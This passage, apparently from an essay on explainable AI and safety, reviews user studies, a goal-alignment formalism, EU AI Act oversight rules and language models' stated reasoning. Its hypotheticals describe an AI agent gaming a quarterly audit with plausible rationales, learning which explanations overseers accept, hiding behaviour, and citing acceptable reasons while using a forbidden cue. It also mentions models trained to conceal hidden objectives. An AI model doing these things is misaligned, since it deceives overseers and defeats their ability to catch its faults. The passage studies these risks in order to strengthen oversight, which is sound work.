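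Both times she was wrong about what the robot could do. An explanation changes her expectations to fit the robot's behavior. In value alignment, the robot has to work out what result she expected and produce it. Sreedharan therefore calls the two problems inverses. He adds that people may also be mistaken because they reason differently from the robot, or because the two don't share a vocabulary. If the robot can't tell good tea from bad, she can't ask it for good tea, however carefully she phrases the request.

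Mechergui and Sreedharan (2023), in *Goal Alignment*, put this into symbols. A stated goal $G^H$ is misaligned with the person's full goal $G^*$ if some plan $\pi$ satisfies the first but not the second:

$$\mathcal{T}(\pi, I^R, D^R) \supseteq G^H \quad \text{but} \quad \mathcal{T}(\pi, I^R, D^R) \not\supseteq G^*$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ gives the facts that are true after the robot carries out the plan, $I^R$ is the real starting situation, and $D^R$ describes what the robot can really do. If the stated goal is "there is tea" and the full goal is "there is tea, made from good leaves", a plan that uses the nearest stale leaves meets the definition.

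The robot could ask whether tea is all she wants, but she would probably say yes. People leave things out because of what they believe about the task, and nobody would think to specify that tea should contain water. So the method uses a plan she suggests, even one the robot can't follow. She might tell it to climb a ladder and fetch the good leaves from the cupboard, not knowing that it can't climb. The robot works out what would be true at the end if she were right about its abilities. There would be tea from good leaves, and the robot would have used the ladder. Her full goal must lie somewhere between what she said and this imagined result:

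$$G^H \subseteq G^* \subseteq \mathcal{T}(\pi^H, I^H, D^H)$$

where $\pi^H$ is her plan and $I^H$ and $D^H$ are her beliefs about the situation and the robot. The robot then asks about the extra facts, using as few questions as it can, and finds that she cares about the leaves but not the ladder.

The connection here between explanation research and value alignment is unusually exact. Mechergui and Sreedharan evaluated the algorithm's computational behavior, not whether people find its questions easy to answer. The method also assumes a lot about the robot, namely that it has an accurate model of its own abilities, a good estimate of what the user believes, and the goal of satisfying her. Only the user is assumed to be mistaken.

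Technical safety researchers worry that none of these assumptions may hold for a large neural network, whose developers may not know what goal it has learned. The framework could also describe a dishonest agent. The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) is mostly about cooperative settings, but it notes that an agent with a model of what people believe about it could use that model to hide its behavior or deceive them.

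### Why the usual experiment could not test this

If the bank replaced its model with an AI agent that handled loans for a year, wrote a reason for each decision and was rewarded according to a quarterly audit, the agent might learn to favor loans that go bad only after the audit. Each reason could be sensible by itself. If an experimenter showed 100 people 50 of the agent's decisions with explanations, they would probably approve of most of the decisions.

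The usual study design would miss the problem for three reasons. Participants judge one case at a time, but the fault is visible only across many loans over months. The researcher scores participants against answers she already knows, such as whether a beer review was positive, and here she would have to know that an apparently good loan was bad. Finally, the models in the decision experiments did not adapt to being studied. A linear model of apartment prices gives the same output whether or not anyone is watching, and LIME's highlights do not depend on how people react to them. But an agent that writes its own reasons can learn which kinds its overseers accept.

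Experimenters had good reasons to design studies this way. Known answers let them count mistakes, and a fixed model lets every participant see the same thing. Planted faults, as in Adebayo's and Kaur's studies, come closer to the technical worry because participants have to find something wrong with the model as a whole. But a cue such as a hospital tag on an X-ray does not change when someone looks for it. Anthropic's search for a hidden objective and the AuditBench models, which researchers had trained not to disclose their hidden behaviors, come closer still to that worry.

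### Findings that carry over anyway

Some of the results depend more on people than on the model, and there is no obvious reason for them to disappear in more capable models. The most important is that a plausible explanation can make people accept a wrong answer. This happened in several, but not all, of the decision experiments, and nobody in them was trying to persuade the participants. If explanations can mislead people by accident, a model that benefits from being believed should be able to mislead them at least as effectively.

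The poor match between ratings and performance may matter even more. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that current alignment techniques depend fundamentally on human feedback, since developers train models partly on which answers people prefer. Buçinca's participants preferred the explanations with which they caught fewer mistakes. If the people whose feedback trains language models have similar preferences, training will reward explanations for being convincing whether or not they are true. No experiment described so far tested this directly, but both premises have some support.

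A third result was that auditors found faults more easily when they already suspected them. This is discouraging for technical safety, where the most serious faults may be ones that nobody has imagined.

### Did this research abandon safety?

SafeML is the best evidence that the two sides were in contact. Krakovna, one of its organizers, writes that a main goal was to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety. Rudin gave an invited talk on interpretability, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell gave one on formalizing value alignment. Both then joined Catherine Olsson and Himabindu Lakkaraju on a panel about overlaps between areas of safety research. Rudin also spoke at the debugging workshop at the same conference, and Lakkaraju later co-wrote the 2022 workshop's interview study of doctors and policymakers. Adrian Weller had already linked WHI with safety research in 2017.

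These contacts came mostly through machine learning research. There is less evidence that they included the people designing user studies at CHI. Safety researchers and user-study designers also had separate funders, who probably did little to bring them together.

Several facts could support the view that this research abandoned safety. The problem of wrong objectives was raised in 2017, with a citation to *Concrete Problems*, but later experimenters hardly addressed it. By 2022, safety appeared in the NeurIPS call only as an adjective. The HCXAI organizers asked how to stop companies from misusing explanations but not how to check whether an explanation was true. Even Sreedharan, who took value alignment seriously and acknowledged its link to existential risk, chose the tea example partly to avoid "sensationalistic discussions".

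The other reading is that these researchers were working on a different part of safety all along. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis because the report sounds professional can harm a patient today. HCXAI's organizers warned about over-trust, and Bansal's and Adebayo's groups measured how often people miss a model's errors. Technical safety plans often rely on a human overseer, and these studies are among the few that show how well overseers perform.

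The second reading fits the record better, because most of the people who ran user studies had never worked on the problem of wrong objectives and so could not have abandoned it. But the two kinds of safety work together still left a gap, since neither side regularly tested whether people could tell when a model gave them false reasons.

More people have since worked on both explainable AI and AI safety. *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023), an MIT doctoral thesis, applies human-centered explainable AI to alignment. Mechergui and Sreedharan's goal-alignment paper appeared at AAAI, a general AI conference, with safety among its keywords. At a Stanford meeting on AI safety, Mark Riedl, who helped organize HCXAI, proposed "normative alignment," meaning that AI should conform to the norms of people's communities. According to the Stanford Center for Ethics in Society, the audience wanted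 to know who would determine those norms.

*Position* (2024) reviews more than 400 papers from HCI, machine learning and related fields. It argues that alignment should run in both directions, so that people also get help understanding and adapting to AI. It reports several research gaps, including long-term interaction, which experiments built around single decisions cannot study. The NeurIPS tutorial *Human-AI Alignment* (2025) covered human feedback, oversight and extreme risks in one morning, and Yoshua Bengio spoke about a safety argument for a proposed kind of AI.

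### Human oversight in European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, turns one of the experimenters' main concerns into a legal requirement. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must design such a system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, overrule it, and remain aware of automation bias, a tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

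The experiments suggest that making people aware of possible faults in a model is a weak safeguard. In Adebayo's 2022 study, people who saw no explanations and received a general warning about spurious signals became less willing to recommend the normal model, but no less willing to recommend the faulty one. The warning that helped in the apartment experiments was much more specific, and Buçinca's group reduced overreliance by changing when people saw the advice.

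Two of the Act's aims may even conflict, because explanations that a bank adds to help its loan officers interpret a score could also lead them to accept more wrong scores. The bank would have to test its own officers to find out, and Article 14 doesn't require such a test.

One person seldom handles oversight alone, either. In a poster at the 2022 NeurIPS workshop, Deborah Morgan and three co-authors pointed out that hierarchical teams make many high-stakes decisions in public services, while "human in the loop" is usually taken to mean an individual. Nearly all the decision experiments also tested individuals. A second reader might catch what the first one missed, or might assume that the first had already checked.

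### Reading a model's stated reasons

In language models, the two kinds of safety overlap because the same system produces both the answer and the explanation. Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2022), in *Beware the Rationalization Trap!*, warned that people understand language differently from how a model represents it, so an explanation that fits their understanding may be a harmful rationalization. They gave three conditions for avoiding this, the first of which is that the explanation be truthful.

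In Sunnie Kim's 2025 experiment, people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when its explanation contradicted itself. This helps users as long as a model's mistakes show up in its text. But developers are also trying to make models more coherent, and a consistent explanation of a wrong answer would not give them that warning.

Stated reasoning can still contain useful information, as it did for the models that Hong and Roth used as readers. But those models only had to predict an answer, which is easier than judging whether it is correct, because a wrong conclusion is very predictable when the reasoning leads smoothly to it.

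Neither study tested whether participants could tell if a model's stated reasoning matched how it made decisions. An experimenter could test this by training two models to use the same forbidden cue, one to disclose this in its stated reasoning and the other to give acceptable reasons instead. Some participants would see only each model's stated reasoning, while others would also see evidence from its internals, and all would decide whether to approve each model. The bank's auditors would face a similar choice if its model had learned to reject people by postcode but always cited their income.
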